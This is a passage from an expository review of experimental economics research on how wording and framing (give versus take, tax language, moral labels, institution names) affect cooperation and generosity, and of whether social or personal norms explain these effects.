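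Other signs of disapproval point the other way. In a fourth experiment in the 2017 paper, Gächter and colleagues let 172 students punish their partners after each of 27 rounds. Players could assign each partner up to five punishment points, each costing the punisher one money unit and the target three. Players punished partners who had contributed less than themselves, and punished them more harshly in the take version.

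If punishment expresses disapproval, the heavier punishment in the take version suggests that people disapprove more of free riding when it means taking. But players also have a practical reason to punish partners they will meet again, since punishment may make them cooperate. Players responded more strongly to being punished in the take version, so punishment was also more useful there. Punishment brought cooperation in the two versions to almost the same level, with the fund averaging 44.1 tokens in the give version and 43.1 in the take version. Gächter and colleagues suggest that players punished more in the take version to make up for weaker voluntary cooperation.

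Guilt does not follow the pattern of the kindness ratings either. Gächter and colleagues measured guilt on a scale from 0 to 100 in the surveys mentioned earlier. Among 347 students, the estimated score for free riding when the others cooperated fully was 76 in the take version and 69 in the give version. When the others contributed nothing, it was 12 in the take version and 17 in the give version. Among 402 Americans, guilt did not differ significantly between the versions. So the students would have felt slightly worse about exploiting cooperative partners in the take version, even though that version has more free riders.

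Ratings of kindness and morality are consistent with the lower cooperation in the take version, but the results on guilt and punishment are not. Punishment is the least direct measure of a norm, because people can punish for other reasons, but the guilt survey is as direct as the kindness survey.

### Whose tokens are they?

One possible reason people are lenient about taking from a fund is that they see part of it as the taker's own. In the bully game, a dictator takes money that started with one other person. But in the take version of the public goods game, the fund holds 80 tokens for four people, and nobody may withdraw more than 20. A player could easily see those 20 tokens as their fair share and think that withdrawing them is no worse than collecting what they are owed.

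This can explain why a norm against taking other people's money has little force in the public goods game. It doesn't as easily explain why people judge it worse to contribute nothing than to take. In the give version, each player starts with 20 tokens of their own, and their claim to those tokens is at least as strong as a claim to a quarter of a common fund. Shared ownership should therefore remove the difference between the versions rather than reverse it.

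Shared ownership also can't explain why players cooperated less in the take version of Goerg and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, because the Talers in that game belonged to one other person. Pessimism about the other player may have outweighed any dislike of taking.

### Less credit for leaving things alone

People may also get less credit for leaving money in a fund than for putting it there, which would give their partners less reason to return the favour. Gächter and colleagues find this idea in revealed altruism, a theory the economists Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj published in 2008. In this theory, people respond to generosity with generosity, and do so more strongly when the generous act changes the starting situation than when it only preserves it.

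Gächter and colleagues illustrate the theory with a player whose utility is

payoff − r × max(0, average contribution of the others − own contribution)

where r is how strongly the player responds to the others' generosity. Each token contributed costs the player 0.6 units. If r is above 0.6, the player matches the others' average contribution, and if r is below 0.6, the player contributes nothing. Suppose r is 0.7 in the give version, where the others have actively contributed, but 0.5 in the take version, where they have only held back. The same person is then a conditional cooperator in the give version and a free rider in the take version.

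The theory predicts the direction of the difference, which theories based only on payoffs can't do. People also rated leaving all the tokens in the fund as less kind than contributing them all, which also supports the theory. Gächter and colleagues conclude that, of the theories they consider, this one comes closest to explaining their results.

The ratings for free riding are harder to explain. People minded less when someone emptied a full fund than when someone left an empty one as it was. If people react more strongly to acts that change the starting situation, they should have minded more. The idea that inaction earns weaker reactions therefore seems to explain reactions to good behaviour but not to bad behaviour. A supporter would need a separate reason why people blame someone so heavily for contributing nothing. Perhaps the give version reminds people of a request for help, which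 it would be rude to ignore, but these surveys had no question about that.

Revealed altruism also concerns personal feelings rather than social norms, because r describes how one person feels about others' generosity. But a norm could produce the same formula. If everyone agrees that people should match their partners, r could measure how much disapproval a player expects for each missing token. As with warm glow, researchers would need appropriateness ratings to tell whether r reflects personal feelings or a norm.

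### A norm of matching

*The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation* (Kölle and Quercia, 2021) used the Krupka-Weber method to collect such ratings for the give version from 179 students in Cologne, who did not play the game. In the game, four players had 20 tokens each, and each token in the fund paid half a unit to every player. Some raters judged contributions by a player who did not know what the others would do. The rest judged contributions by a player who knew that the others had contributed an average of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens.

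When the player knew what the others had done, raters considered it most appropriate to match them exactly. The table shows some of the average ratings, from −1 to 1.

| Player's contribution | Others contribute 0 | Others contribute 10 | Others contribute 20 | Others' contributions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.83 | −0.91 | −0.79 |
| 10 | −0.28 | 0.89 | −0.57 | 0.28 |
| 20 | −0.54 | −0.42 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

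Raters found it quite acceptable to contribute nothing if the others did the same. They even considered it inappropriate to contribute 20 tokens to a group of free riders, perhaps because it lets people take advantage of the contributor or makes them look bad. But when the player didn't know what the others would do, raters thought it best to contribute everything.

Kölle and Quercia compared these ratings with the choices of 64 other students. In the simultaneous game, the raters expected players to contribute 10.3 tokens on average, and players contributed 9.6, about half of what the raters considered most appropriate. When players knew what the others had contributed, they came much closer to the norm but still contributed somewhat less than the others on average.

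Kölle and Quercia then estimated Krupka and Weber's formula. The ratings predicted choices well when players knew the others' contributions, with a norm weight of 2.54, but the estimated weight was about zero in the simultaneous game. They take this as support for Bicchieri's view that people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to do so.

The result for the simultaneous game is weaker than it looks, because the effects of payoffs and ratings are very hard to estimate separately. Each extra token costs a player the same amount of money and nearly always raises the rating, so payoffs fall almost in step as ratings rise. The margin of error around the norm weight runs from about −2.7 to 2.6, which just includes the estimate from the other game, so players may well have cared about the norm just as much in both.

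A norm of matching what others do helps explain why the take version has opposite effects in different games. A dictator has nobody to match, so what seems appropriate may depend on ownership. In a public goods game, people can judge a player by what the others do, and this may matter more than who first held the tokens. If players also expect each other to contribute less in the take version, following the same norm would lead them to contribute less themselves.

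But changed expectations can't be the whole explanation. Gächter and colleagues asked people what they would do at each level of contribution by others, and still found fewer conditional cooperators in the take version. A norm of matching others could explain this only if people in the take version thought matching was less important, or felt less bound by the norm because they expected fewer people in their position to follow it.

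Kölle and Quercia's estimates suggest roughly how much the norm would have to change for the average player to prefer free riding to matching the others' contributions. They estimate a weight of 0.379 on each unit of money and 2.54 on each point of the norm rating. If the other players all contribute 20 tokens, matching them costs 10 units, which lowers a player's utility by 3.79 compared with free riding. Matching also raises the rating from −0.91 to 0.91, which adds 2.54 × 1.82 = 4.62, so the average player prefers to match. This preference reverses if the difference between the two ratings falls below 3.79 ÷ 2.54 = 1.49. For that to happen in the take version, people would have to judge free riding about 0.33 points less harshly, or matching that much less favourably, or some combination of the two.

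A change of that size is plausible. It is larger than the average gap of about 0.2 that Krupka and Weber found between the selfish choices in their two dictator games, but smaller than Huffman and colleagues' largest estimate of 0.43. Players who are close to indifferent would need a smaller change.

None of the experiments described here tested the norm explanation's central claim, that norms differ between the give and take versions, in an ordinary public goods game. None had participants rate both how appropriate it is to contribute 5 tokens and how appropriate it is to withdraw 15. Kölle and Quercia collected such ratings only for the give version, and the surveys that covered both versions asked about kindness, morality or guilt. The closest comparison is Camera and colleagues' experiment, in which ratings were similar in the share and take versions, but those students judged an administrator's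 choice, not how much to contribute.

### When the rule is explicit

If people cooperate less in the take version because they are unsure what others would approve of, stating a rule should increase cooperation. Wyszynski and Bauer tested both versions with an explicit rule in an online experiment with 202 participants. The rule was that everyone should end up with exactly 1,000 points in their personal account before sharing what was in a joint account.

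In the give version, participants started with between 1,200 and 2,000 points, and the rule was to put everything above 1,000 into the joint account. In the take version, they started with between 0 and 800 points, and the rule was to take only enough to reach 1,000. If all 100 members of a group followed the rule, the joint account held 60,000 points at the end and each member received 600 of them, for a total of 1,600. Participants had to state that they agreed with the rule before they could choose.

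Even so, 50 of the 101 participants in the take version broke the rule, compared with 33 of 101 in the give version. Those who broke it kept or took roughly 400 points too many on average, with no significant difference between the versions. The take version therefore seems to have increased the number of people who broke the rule, but not the amount by which they broke it.

This seems to suggest that the difference between giving and taking doesn't depend on people being unsure about the norm, because all participants read what they should do and still complied less in the take version. A supporter of the norm explanation could reply that people may know a rule but think others would mind less if they broke it by taking. Wyszynski and Bauer did not ask about this.

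Their two versions also differ in ways that could matter more than the wording. People in the take version started below 1,000 points and received nothing from the joint account unless they reached that level, so they had a reason to take points that did not apply to people in the give version. They may also have felt poorer. The temptation to break the rule also differed, because someone who had to give 200 points could gain at most 200 by breaking it, while someone allowed to take 200 could take up to 1,200.

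The experiment also differs from a standard public goods game because the joint account did not grow, so following the rule made the group's earnings more equal but not larger. About a quarter of the participants ended with fewer than 1,000 points and so lost their share of the joint account. Wyszynski and Bauer call this behaviour altruistic but say they don't know the reasons for it. Some of these participants may have misunderstood the game.

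## Do the same words affect different groups differently?

If wording works by bringing a norm to mind, its effect should depend on which norms the reader has learned. Two groups with different norms could read the same words and change their behaviour in opposite ways. Explanations that treat all players alike don't predict this. If wording matters only because people enjoy doing good more than they dislike doing harm, for example, changing it should shift both groups in the same direction.

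A difference in the *size* of the effect would be much weaker evidence than a difference in its direction. In Krupka and Weber's formula, people who care only about money ignore any change in norms, so one group might react less because it has more such people. It might also react less because it read the instructions less carefully. Neither would make a group react in the opposite direction.

Even opposite reactions, such as those to the community title in Bonn and St. Gallen, are hard to interpret unless each group has rated how appropriate the possible choices are under each description.

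### Democrats, Republicans and taxes

Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, compared American Democrats and Republicans in a laboratory. They described a series of dictator games in either neutral language or the politically charged language of taxation. The wording changed both norms and choices, but differently for each party. Tax language made Democrats favour equal outcomes and Republicans reluctant to redistribute money, even when this left them worse off.

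The Republicans' choices fit a rule that money should stay with whoever has it, which could be a shared norm or a private conviction. Selfishness can't explain their behaviour, because if tax language had merely given them an excuse to keep money, they would still have redistributed whenever they stood to gain.

*Social norms and identity driven choice* (2014), an earlier online study by the same researchers, shows how they measured party norms. They recruited 296 Americans to play dictator games and 393 others to rate the possible choices. Each game used 10 tokens worth 10 cents apiece. The players made a decision for every possible starting point, from holding no tokens themselves to holding all 10.

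Some participants read a neutral description of the games. The others first did short tasks about politics, such as saying whether Barack Obama or Mitt Romney had won particular states in 2012, and then read about the games as tax redistribution. Raters in the political version judged what "a Democrat" or "a Republican" would think appropriate, and earned money for matching the ratings of someone from their own party. Raters in the neutral version tried to match any other participant.

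The table shows average ratings in the political version, from −1 to 1, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Dictator starts with | Dictator ends with | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10 | 0.12 | −0.54 |
| 10 tokens | 5 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 tokens | 0 | −0.79 | −0.50 |
| 0 tokens | 10 | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| 0 tokens | 5 | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0 tokens | 0 | 0.10 | −0.36 |

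Democrats considered an equal split the most appropriate choice wherever the tokens started. Republicans preferred to leave the tokens where they were, even if that left the dictator with nothing. But their ratings of this choice were only slightly above zero, so they may have disagreed with each other or had no strong view. The regression also fits straight lines to the ratings, which could hide a sharp peak at the most popular choice.

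These ratings imply different choices for the two parties. With the weights that Chang and colleagues estimated for each party, a Republican dictator who starts with all 10 tokens scores 2.2 for keeping them and 0.5 for splitting them equally. For a Democrat, the equal split scores higher, at 3.1 compared with 1.8 for keeping everything.

### Did the parties really react differently?

Dictators' choices moved in the expected directions, but by less than this example might suggest. The next table shows the average number of tokens they kept, again calculated from the regression estimates.

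| Dictators | Version | Started with 0 | Started with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Neutral | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Republicans | Political | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Democrats | Neutral | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Democrats | Political | 5.1 | 6.7 |

When dictators started with nothing, Republicans and Democrats both took about 1.4 or 1.5 fewer tokens in the political version than in the neutral one. The parties moved in opposite directions only when dictators started with all the tokens. Republicans then kept about 0.4 more than in the neutral version, and Democrats kept about 0.4 less.

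It is unclear whether the political version increased the difference between Republicans and Democrats. Chang and colleagues point out that the parties behaved significantly differently in that version but not in the neutral one. However, for each extra token at the start, Republicans kept 0.17 tokens more than Democrats did in the political version and 0.10 more in the neutral version. The gap between these figures is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.10, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. The neutral version had only 26 Republican dictators, too few to measure their behaviour precisely.

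The evidence from the ratings is stronger. When the dictator started with all 10 tokens, Republicans rated keeping all of them more favourably in the political version than in the neutral one, while Democrats' ratings did not change significantly. Republicans also rated an equal split much less favourably in the political version. However, raters in that version had to say what a member of their party would think, which might have changed Republicans' answers even if the instructions had never mentioned tax.

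The researchers then tested which ratings best predicted choices in the political version. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Like the AIC described earlier, it is lower when a model fits better. These scores are for dictators who started with either all of the tokens or none.

| Ratings used to predict choices | Republican dictators | Democratic dictators |
|---|---|---|
| None, only money matters | 530 | 1,343 |
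| Own party, political version | 474 | 1,158 |
| Own party, neutral version | 519 | 1,099 |
| Other party, political version | 536 | 1,237 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because there were more Democrats than Republicans. The Republicans' results are what the norm explanation predicts. Their own party's ratings from the political version fitted best, while Democrats' ratings gave a worse score than leaving norms out.

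The Democrats' results support the norm explanation less well. Their own party's ratings predicted their choices better than Republicans' ratings did, but the best predictions came from Democrats who had rated the neutral version. If political language had changed Democrats' behaviour by changing the norm, the ratings from the version they played should have fitted better. When Chang and colleagues instead compared dictators who started with 10 tokens or 5, the two sets of Democratic ratings fitted equally well.

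The researchers also fitted these models only to choices from the political version, so the models don't show how much of the effect of wording the ratings explain. The models do show that norms help explain why dictators chose differently as the starting amounts changed. To explain the effect of wording, a model would have to predict how choices change between the neutral and political versions.

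The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the tax wording, because it changed the wording and the political tasks together, although the paper's abstract describes varying them separately. Pictures of politicians might have had the same effect without any mention of tax.

### Could beliefs or dislike of tax explain the difference?

Differences between parties could also come from what people expect of others. Dimant found in *Hate Trumps Love* that pessimism about how much the other political side would cooperate could explain the conflict between the two sides, even though people were not actually unwilling to cooperate. A political description of a prisoner's dilemma could therefore lower cooperation by reminding players of opponents they distrust.

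Both studies by Chang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using dictator games, although guilt aversion is still a possible explanation. A Democrat might think that recipients expect a larger share when the game is about tax, while a Republican might not. The online study can't rule this out because it did not ask dictators what they thought recipients expected.

Attitudes to the word "tax" are harder to separate from norms. A Republican might find the word annoying and refuse to redistribute, whatever other Republicans think. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) proposes that language can trigger emotions as well as norms, and both could affect a choice. Capraro and colleagues also group the 2019 study with experiments on morally loaded words, which raises the possibility that tax language appeals to personal morals.

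The starting amounts help rule out the simplest version of this objection. If annoyance at tax only made Republicans hold on to more money, they would not have taken less in the political version when they started with nothing. But someone who objects to redistribution in principle would refuse both to give up tokens and to take someone else's, and a Republican norm against redistribution would lead to the same choices.

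Paying raters to match other members of their party can't fully separate opinions from norms, because people who dislike taxes may reasonably expect others in their party to dislike them too. In an appendix to their 2014 paper, Chang and colleagues also show that a model without norms, in which party and wording change how much dictators care about the recipient's money, can be written in the same mathematical form as their own. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish the two models, and the researchers say it is unclear which part of this concern for others the measured norms capture.

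A better test would vary the political tasks and the tax wording separately. It could also tell some Republicans, as suggested earlier, about Republican raters who approved of equal splits. This information should affect people who simply dislike taxes much less than people who follow their party's norm.

### Names from local institutions

A description can also mean different things to people who live with different institutions. Lightner, Barclay and Hagen (2017), in *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, cite fieldwork by Henrich and colleagues among the Orma of Kenya. Players there recognised the public goods game as *harambee*, a local custom of raising money for the good of the group, and cooperated at high rates.

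This is a plausible example of people following a familiar norm in an unfamiliar game. But the Orma players made the comparison to *harambee* themselves, and the researchers had no second group that was kept from making it. The players might have cooperated just as much without thinking of *harambee*. They may also have expected others to contribute because people usually do so at a *harambee*, whether or not they feel obliged to.

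Other researchers named the institution in the instructions. The table shows the average share of their money that people transferred or contributed, based on figures collected by Lightner and colleagues.

| Participants | Game | Name of the institution | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai in Kenya | Trust game | *Osotua* | 35% | 28% |
| Maasai and American students | Trust game | *Osotua* | 56% | 45% |
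| Fishers and reindeer herders in Kamchatka, Russia | Public goods game | *Sovkhoz* or *obshchina* | 97% | 86% |

*Osotua* is a lasting relationship in which Maasai people give each other gifts when they are in need. *Sovkhoz* and *obshchina* are collective institutions through which people in Kamchatka share resources. Transfers and contributions were lower with each of these names than without it, although one might expect the names to make people more generous.

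Norms could still explain this. If an *osotua* partner should give only in response to need, a player whose partner has not asked for anything may see no reason to send much. In Kamchatka, people already contributed nearly everything without the name, so adding it could hardly have raised contributions. But these are explanations after the fact, and ratings collected in advance would show whether people thought they should contribute less under the named institution.

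The experiment with American students also complicates the idea that norms depend on upbringing. The title of Cronk and Wasielewski's 2008 paper calls *osotua* "an unfamiliar social norm" and says it rapidly produced framing effects. If people can learn another group's norm shortly before playing, groups with very different backgrounds may react the same way to the norm's name.

### Bankers and customers

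Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party or culture. Democrats and Republicans may differ in income, age and many other ways that affect how they play. Lightner and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly giving people different roles in the same story.

The study's online participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, in this case $1, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The analysis included 472 people. Some read standard instructions, while others read a detailed story about exchanging currency at a bank. The proposer was the customer in one version of the story and the banker in the other.

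Proposers with the standard instructions offered an average of 42%. The story had a very large effect, lowering the average offer to 19% when the proposer was a customer and raising it to 82% when the proposer was a banker. In both versions, proposers on average suggested that the banker should get a little under a fifth of the money.

Most proposers also made offers close to what they considered a fair bank fee. When asked afterwards, participants said that a fair fee for exchanging currency in real life would be about 8% on average. Over 70% of proposers in each role gave the banker a share within 10 cents of the fee they had named. The rest tended to offer something closer to an equal split.

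This supports the idea that people apply a familiar rule once they recognise the situation. It is weaker evidence that they do so to win approval, because proposers in an ultimatum game also have a financial reason to follow the rule. A customer who thinks the banker will accept a small fee has no need to offer more. The story could therefore have affected offers only by changing what customers expected bankers to accept, and about 69% of bankers who were offered less than half did accept.

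In an earlier pilot with 374 people, those with a lot of experience of exchanging currency behaved much like those with little. Lightner and colleagues suggest that inexperienced people may have relied on what they knew of similar situations, such as paying a fee at a cash machine. If so, people can know a situation's norms without direct experience of it.

A detailed story also did not always make people behave more alike. The researchers gave another group a story about a windfall that two people should split fairly. They expected offers to vary less than with the standard instructions, but the difference in variation was not significant. Equal splits were already common with the standard instructions (72%, compared with 85% with the story), so many people may have thought of a fair split without being told.

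It is somewhat uncertain who these results apply to, because the researchers excluded 39% of the people who had made offers for dropping out or failing attention checks. The excluded people often offered nothing in the standard and windfall versions. Including them only slightly changed the comparison between bankers, customers and people with standard instructions.

### What players think of without a title

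Neutral instructions can remind people of different situations. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling asked Americans whether a public goods game with no title reminded them of teamwork. Other participants played the same game under the title "The Teamwork Game" or "The Paying Taxes Game".

The largest study with real payments had 528 participants. Each could contribute up to 100 units, and a randomly chosen tenth of participants received the money they earned.

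| Version | Thought of teamwork, or had the teamwork title | Did not think of teamwork, or had the tax title |
|---|---|---|
| With a title | 58.6 | 49.9 |
| No title, asked after choosing | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| No title, asked before choosing | 52.7 | 39.1 |

People who thought of teamwork contributed more, whether or not the title suggested it. The difference between the two titles is slightly less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 or 7% of the time. People given the teamwork title contributed about 4 units more than people who had no title and answered the question afterwards, and people given the tax title contributed about 5 units less. Neither of these differences is large enough to distinguish from chance.

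People who are already cooperative might also be more likely to think of teamwork. Eriksson and Strimling doubt that this explains the result, partly because a Japanese study of the prisoner's dilemma found a similar relationship regardless of how much people generally cared about others' earnings. They also changed people's associations by telling them what others commonly contributed. Among participants told that others commonly contributed everything, 79% thought of teamwork, compared with 63% of those told that others commonly contributed nothing.

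That experiment also shows that associations and beliefs are hard to separate. Telling people what others do changed what the game reminded them of, so expectations can affect associations as well as the reverse. In two studies with hypothetical money, people with the same expectations contributed similar amounts whether or not they had teamwork in mind. Eriksson and Strimling leave open whether thinking of teamwork matters because of norms, expectations or a sense that everyone's interests are aligned.

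In Eriksson and Strimling's study, people who spontaneously thought of paying taxes contributed about as much as those who did not. Thinking of taxes may have no effect on contributions, or it may raise some people's and lower others'. If it made 60% of players contribute 5 units more and the other 40% contribute 7.5 units less, the average would not change. The reported averages combine Democrats and Republicans, so they can't show whether the parties reacted in opposite ways.

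## Social norms or personal morals?

A Republican who refuses to redistribute money when the wording mentions taxes may be following the party's norm or a private conviction. Most framing effects are ambiguous in the same way. The word "steal" may put people off because they think others disapprove of stealing, or because they themselves think it is wrong.

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, argue that personal morals matter more. They point out that people play most of these games once and anonymously, so nobody can praise or blame them afterwards. Their formula is like Krupka and Weber's, but with each player's own moral ratings in place of the shared ones:

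u(a) = v(π(a)) + μP(a)

Here v(π(a)) is the value of the money the player gets, P(a) is how right the player personally thinks action a is, and μ is how much the player cares about doing right. On this view, a frame changes behaviour by changing P.

In a 2015 experiment cited by Capraro and Perc, Schram and Charness gave dictators advice from third parties about the injunctive norm. The advice made dictators more generous only when others could see their choices. In other experiments, asking people what they personally thought was right increased giving in the dictator game and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also raised online donations to charities by 44%.

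But Capraro and Perc also report that prompting people to think about the injunctive norm had a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. *Social norms with private values* (D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2020) treated personal values and normative expectations as separate influences and found that normative expectations affected generosity in a variant of the dictator game.

The argument from anonymity is also weaker than it looks. Anonymity gives people less reason to worry about their reputation, but a person may dislike doing what others would condemn even if nobody finds out. Krupka and Weber's account allows for this, since it includes private shame and pride.

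### Six names for the same choice

In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, dictators had only two options: they got 50 cents and the other person got nothing, or the reverse. This let the researchers change the instructions by a single word. Some of the 567 participants chose between "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant", others chose between "give" and "don't give", and the rest saw versions with "take", "demand", "donate" or "boost". Everyone had to identify correctly which option paid each person more, so confusion is unlikely to explain the results.

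Another 221 people, who made no choices about money, rated how morally right or wrong each action was. Capraro and Vanzo put these ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and subtracted the rating of the selfish action from that of the unselfish one. This difference, the moral gap, is large when people think the unselfish action is much better than the selfish one. The table is based on the researchers' regression estimates. Its last column shows how often we would expect people to choose unselfishly if their choices depended only on the moral gap.

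| Word | Unselfish choices | Moral gap, relative to "steal" | Unselfish choices expected from the moral gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Take | 15% | −0.33 | 17% |
| Demand | 15% | −0.49 | 12% |
| Donate | 12% | −0.61 | 10% |
| Give | 9% | −0.66 | 9% |
| Boost | 5% | −0.77 | 7% |

The moral ratings account for the differences very well. The six words fall in the same order by rating as by choice, and the expected rates are all within 3 percentage points of the actual ones. However, with only about 95 dictators per word, much of that order could be due to chance. "Steal" produced significantly more unselfish choices than every other word, and "boost" produced significantly fewer than "take" and "demand", but the four words in between did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between "take" and "give" has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the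 experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 8-point average in Flage's analysis.

We also can't tell from the ratings whose opinion mattered to the dictators. The raters gave their own moral views, but they didn't make the choices. The average moral view of a group of strangers is a reasonable measure of a social norm, and Huffman and colleagues used evaluators to measure one in much the same way. To show that personal morals were responsible, researchers would need to collect the dictators' own ratings and find that those who thought worst of stealing were the least willing to choose it.

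"Steal" may also do more than express disapproval, because it implies that the money belongs to the other person. Capraro and Vanzo leave open whether the words affected moral judgements by changing who seemed to own the money.

### When the right choice is unclear

Most people agree that sharing is the right thing to do in a dictator game. In 2018, Capraro and Rand studied a game in which the right choice is less obvious. In this trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and an efficient one, which is unequal but gives the group more in total. In one version, the equal option pays all three people 13 cents, and the efficient option pays one of the other two people 23 cents instead. The person choosing gets 13 cents either way, so self-interest favours neither option.

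As Capraro, Halpern and Perc describe, people chose the efficient option more often when it was labelled "more generous", and the equal option more often when it was labelled "more fair". The labels also changed which option people thought was right. Someone who simply preferred equality, or a larger total, would have chosen the same option under both labels.

The instructions in Capraro's *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) attach the words "be nice" to a different option in each of two versions. In one version, all three people start with 13 cents, and being nice adds 2 cents for the person choosing and 10 cents for one of the others. In the other version, they start with the unequal amounts this would produce, and being nice means equalizing them, which leaves two people with less money and nobody with more. Capraro, Halpern and Perc report that labels can push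 people towards such an option. This is a problem for Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's attempt to derive norms from payoffs, because in their theory an outcome that is worse for some people and better for nobody can't be the more appropriate one.

People who chose whichever option had the moral label also tended to give more in a dictator game and cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma. Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, point out that a fixed taste for equality or efficiency can't explain this link. The link suggests that some people have a general wish to do what is right, but they could be judging this by their own standards or by other people's.

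Two studies compared the influence of different norms in the trade-off game. According to Capraro and Perc, Capraro and Rand found that people tended to follow their personal norm when it conflicted with what most others did. This is evidence against the importance of descriptive norms, but it doesn't test injunctive ones. *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms on the trade-off* (2020) makes the more relevant comparison, between personal and injunctive norms. Prompts about each had similar effects, and when the two norms conflicted, some people followed one and some the other. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that others' approval matters much less than personal morals.

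### Does it matter who is watching?

People might follow moral labels because they learn from the labels how to look good. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, 2020) tested this in two online experiments with 3,610 people. Participants played the trade-off game with either neutral labels or the word "fair" attached to the equal option. They then played a trust game, in which a new partner decided how much money to send them. Half the participants knew this partner would first see their choice in the trade-off game, so they had a financial reason to appear trustworthy. The others knew their choice would stay private.

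The table shows how many people chose the equal option, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates for the two experiments together.

| Who saw the choice | Neutral labels | Equal option called "fair" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45% | 59% | 14 points |
| The next partner | 42% | 61% | 19 points |

The label's effect in private was 74% as large as when the partner could see the choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If people followed the label only to impress others, it should have had little effect in private. This is good evidence against the simplest reputation account, in which people consciously work out who will see what they do.

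An audience may still make a difference. The two experiments together could reliably detect an increase of about 9 points in the label's effect, but not one of 5 points. In the larger experiment, being observed significantly strengthened the effect among people who had answered every comprehension question correctly. This analysis was exploratory, but these people were the most likely to have understood who would see their choice.

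A subtler explanation based on reputation can fit the results. In everyday life, people often can't be sure that nobody will find out what they did, so they may get into the habit of acting as if someone is watching. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin consider this possible, but it is difficult to test because it predicts that labels will work both in public and in private. Either way, the experiment provides more evidence about reputation than about injunctive norms, since people can care about what others would approve of without expecting anyone to find out what they did.

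### Cheating and the fear of punishment

Being observed may matter more when observers can punish. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had people in Germany play 20 rounds, each with a different partner. Some participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", while others chose between "A" and "B". Two cooperators earned 10 cents each, and two cheaters earned nothing. If only one player cheated, the cheater gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. After each round, participants could pay up to 9 cents to take away ten times as much from their partner. Participants didn't know that a computer played their partners and cooperated in half of the rounds.

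In the first experiment, with 98 people, partners could not punish, and the moral labels had no noticeable effect on cooperation. In the second, with 93 people, partners who had cooperated always punished participants who had cheated. There the moral labels significantly increased cooperation, though the reported effect size implies a rise of no more than about 8 percentage points. The result is also less certain than it appears, because the analysis treats each person's 20 choices as if they came from different people.

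Mieth and colleagues suggest that experiencing punishment makes social norms more important to people, so a label that brings a norm to mind has more effect. This supports the view that other people's reactions matter. But punishment also changed which choice paid more. In the first experiment, a participant who always cheated earned an average of

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 cents per round

while one who always cooperated earned 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. In the second experiment, punishment cost a cheater between 10 and 90 cents. If the average was 50, always cheating earned

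0.5 × (20 − 50) + 0.5 × 0 = −15 cents per round

while always cooperating still earned nothing. A purely selfish player who noticed this would cooperate. The label "I cheat" may simply have helped people predict which choice their partners would punish, in which case neither kind of norm is needed to explain the extra cooperation. Researchers could test this by telling all players exactly when and how severely partners punish.

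The participants' use of punishment is more informative. In both experiments, the moral labels made people more likely to pay to punish a partner who had cheated, even when the punishers had cheated in the same round themselves. So in the first experiment, the labels apparently made people judge cheating more harshly without making them cheat less. This is a problem for the view that wording changes behavior by changing what people think is right. A supporter of that view could reply that the labels did make people think worse of cheating, but not enough to give up 10 cents a round.

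### Measuring both norms in the same people

A direct way to compare the two kinds of norm is to measure both and see which one better predicts what each person does. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, did this with the formula

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γS(a) + δP(a)

where S(a) is how appropriate the player thinks society finds the action, P(a) is how appropriate the player personally finds it, and γ and δ are the weights on these two ratings.

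Participants first went online to rate the possible actions in four games, once according to society's opinion and once according to their own. The researchers used a version of the Krupka-Weber method for society's opinion, but paid nothing for personal opinions, which have no correct answer. About four weeks later, the participants played the games in a laboratory. The delay made them less likely to remember their ratings and try to act consistently with them. The games were a dictator game, a version in which a tax took 40% of whatever the dictator sent, an ultimatum game, and a game in which a bystander could punish a selfish dictator.

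The two kinds of rating were correlated, but many people gave different answers about society and about themselves. In most comparisons, a model that used both norms to predict behaviour fitted better than a model with either one alone, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. In the rest, the model with only personal norms nearly always fitted best.

Bašić and Verrina also told some participants in advance that they would have to stand up at the end, say their first name and read out what they had chosen. These participants gave more weight to social norms than the others did, both in the pooled data from all four games and in two of the games separately. They gave about the same weight to personal norms. An audience therefore seems to make people care more about others' approval without making them care less about their own convictions.

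People who intend to keep the money might persuade themselves that keeping it is right, in which case their personal ratings would reflect what they want rather than influence it. Bašić and Verrina ran several checks and found little sign of this. For example, personal ratings still predicted choices among people who said they did not fully remember the online session. But the researchers did not change anyone's personal norm, so they can't fully establish that it affects behaviour.

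They also described each game in only one way. This matters because the norm that best predicts *who* is generous need not be the one that explains a framing effect. Suppose everyone has the same idea of what society approves of, but people's personal views differ widely. Then only the personal views can predict which dictators give more than others. A new description could still make the average dictator more generous by changing that shared idea.

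### Putting the words into the utility function

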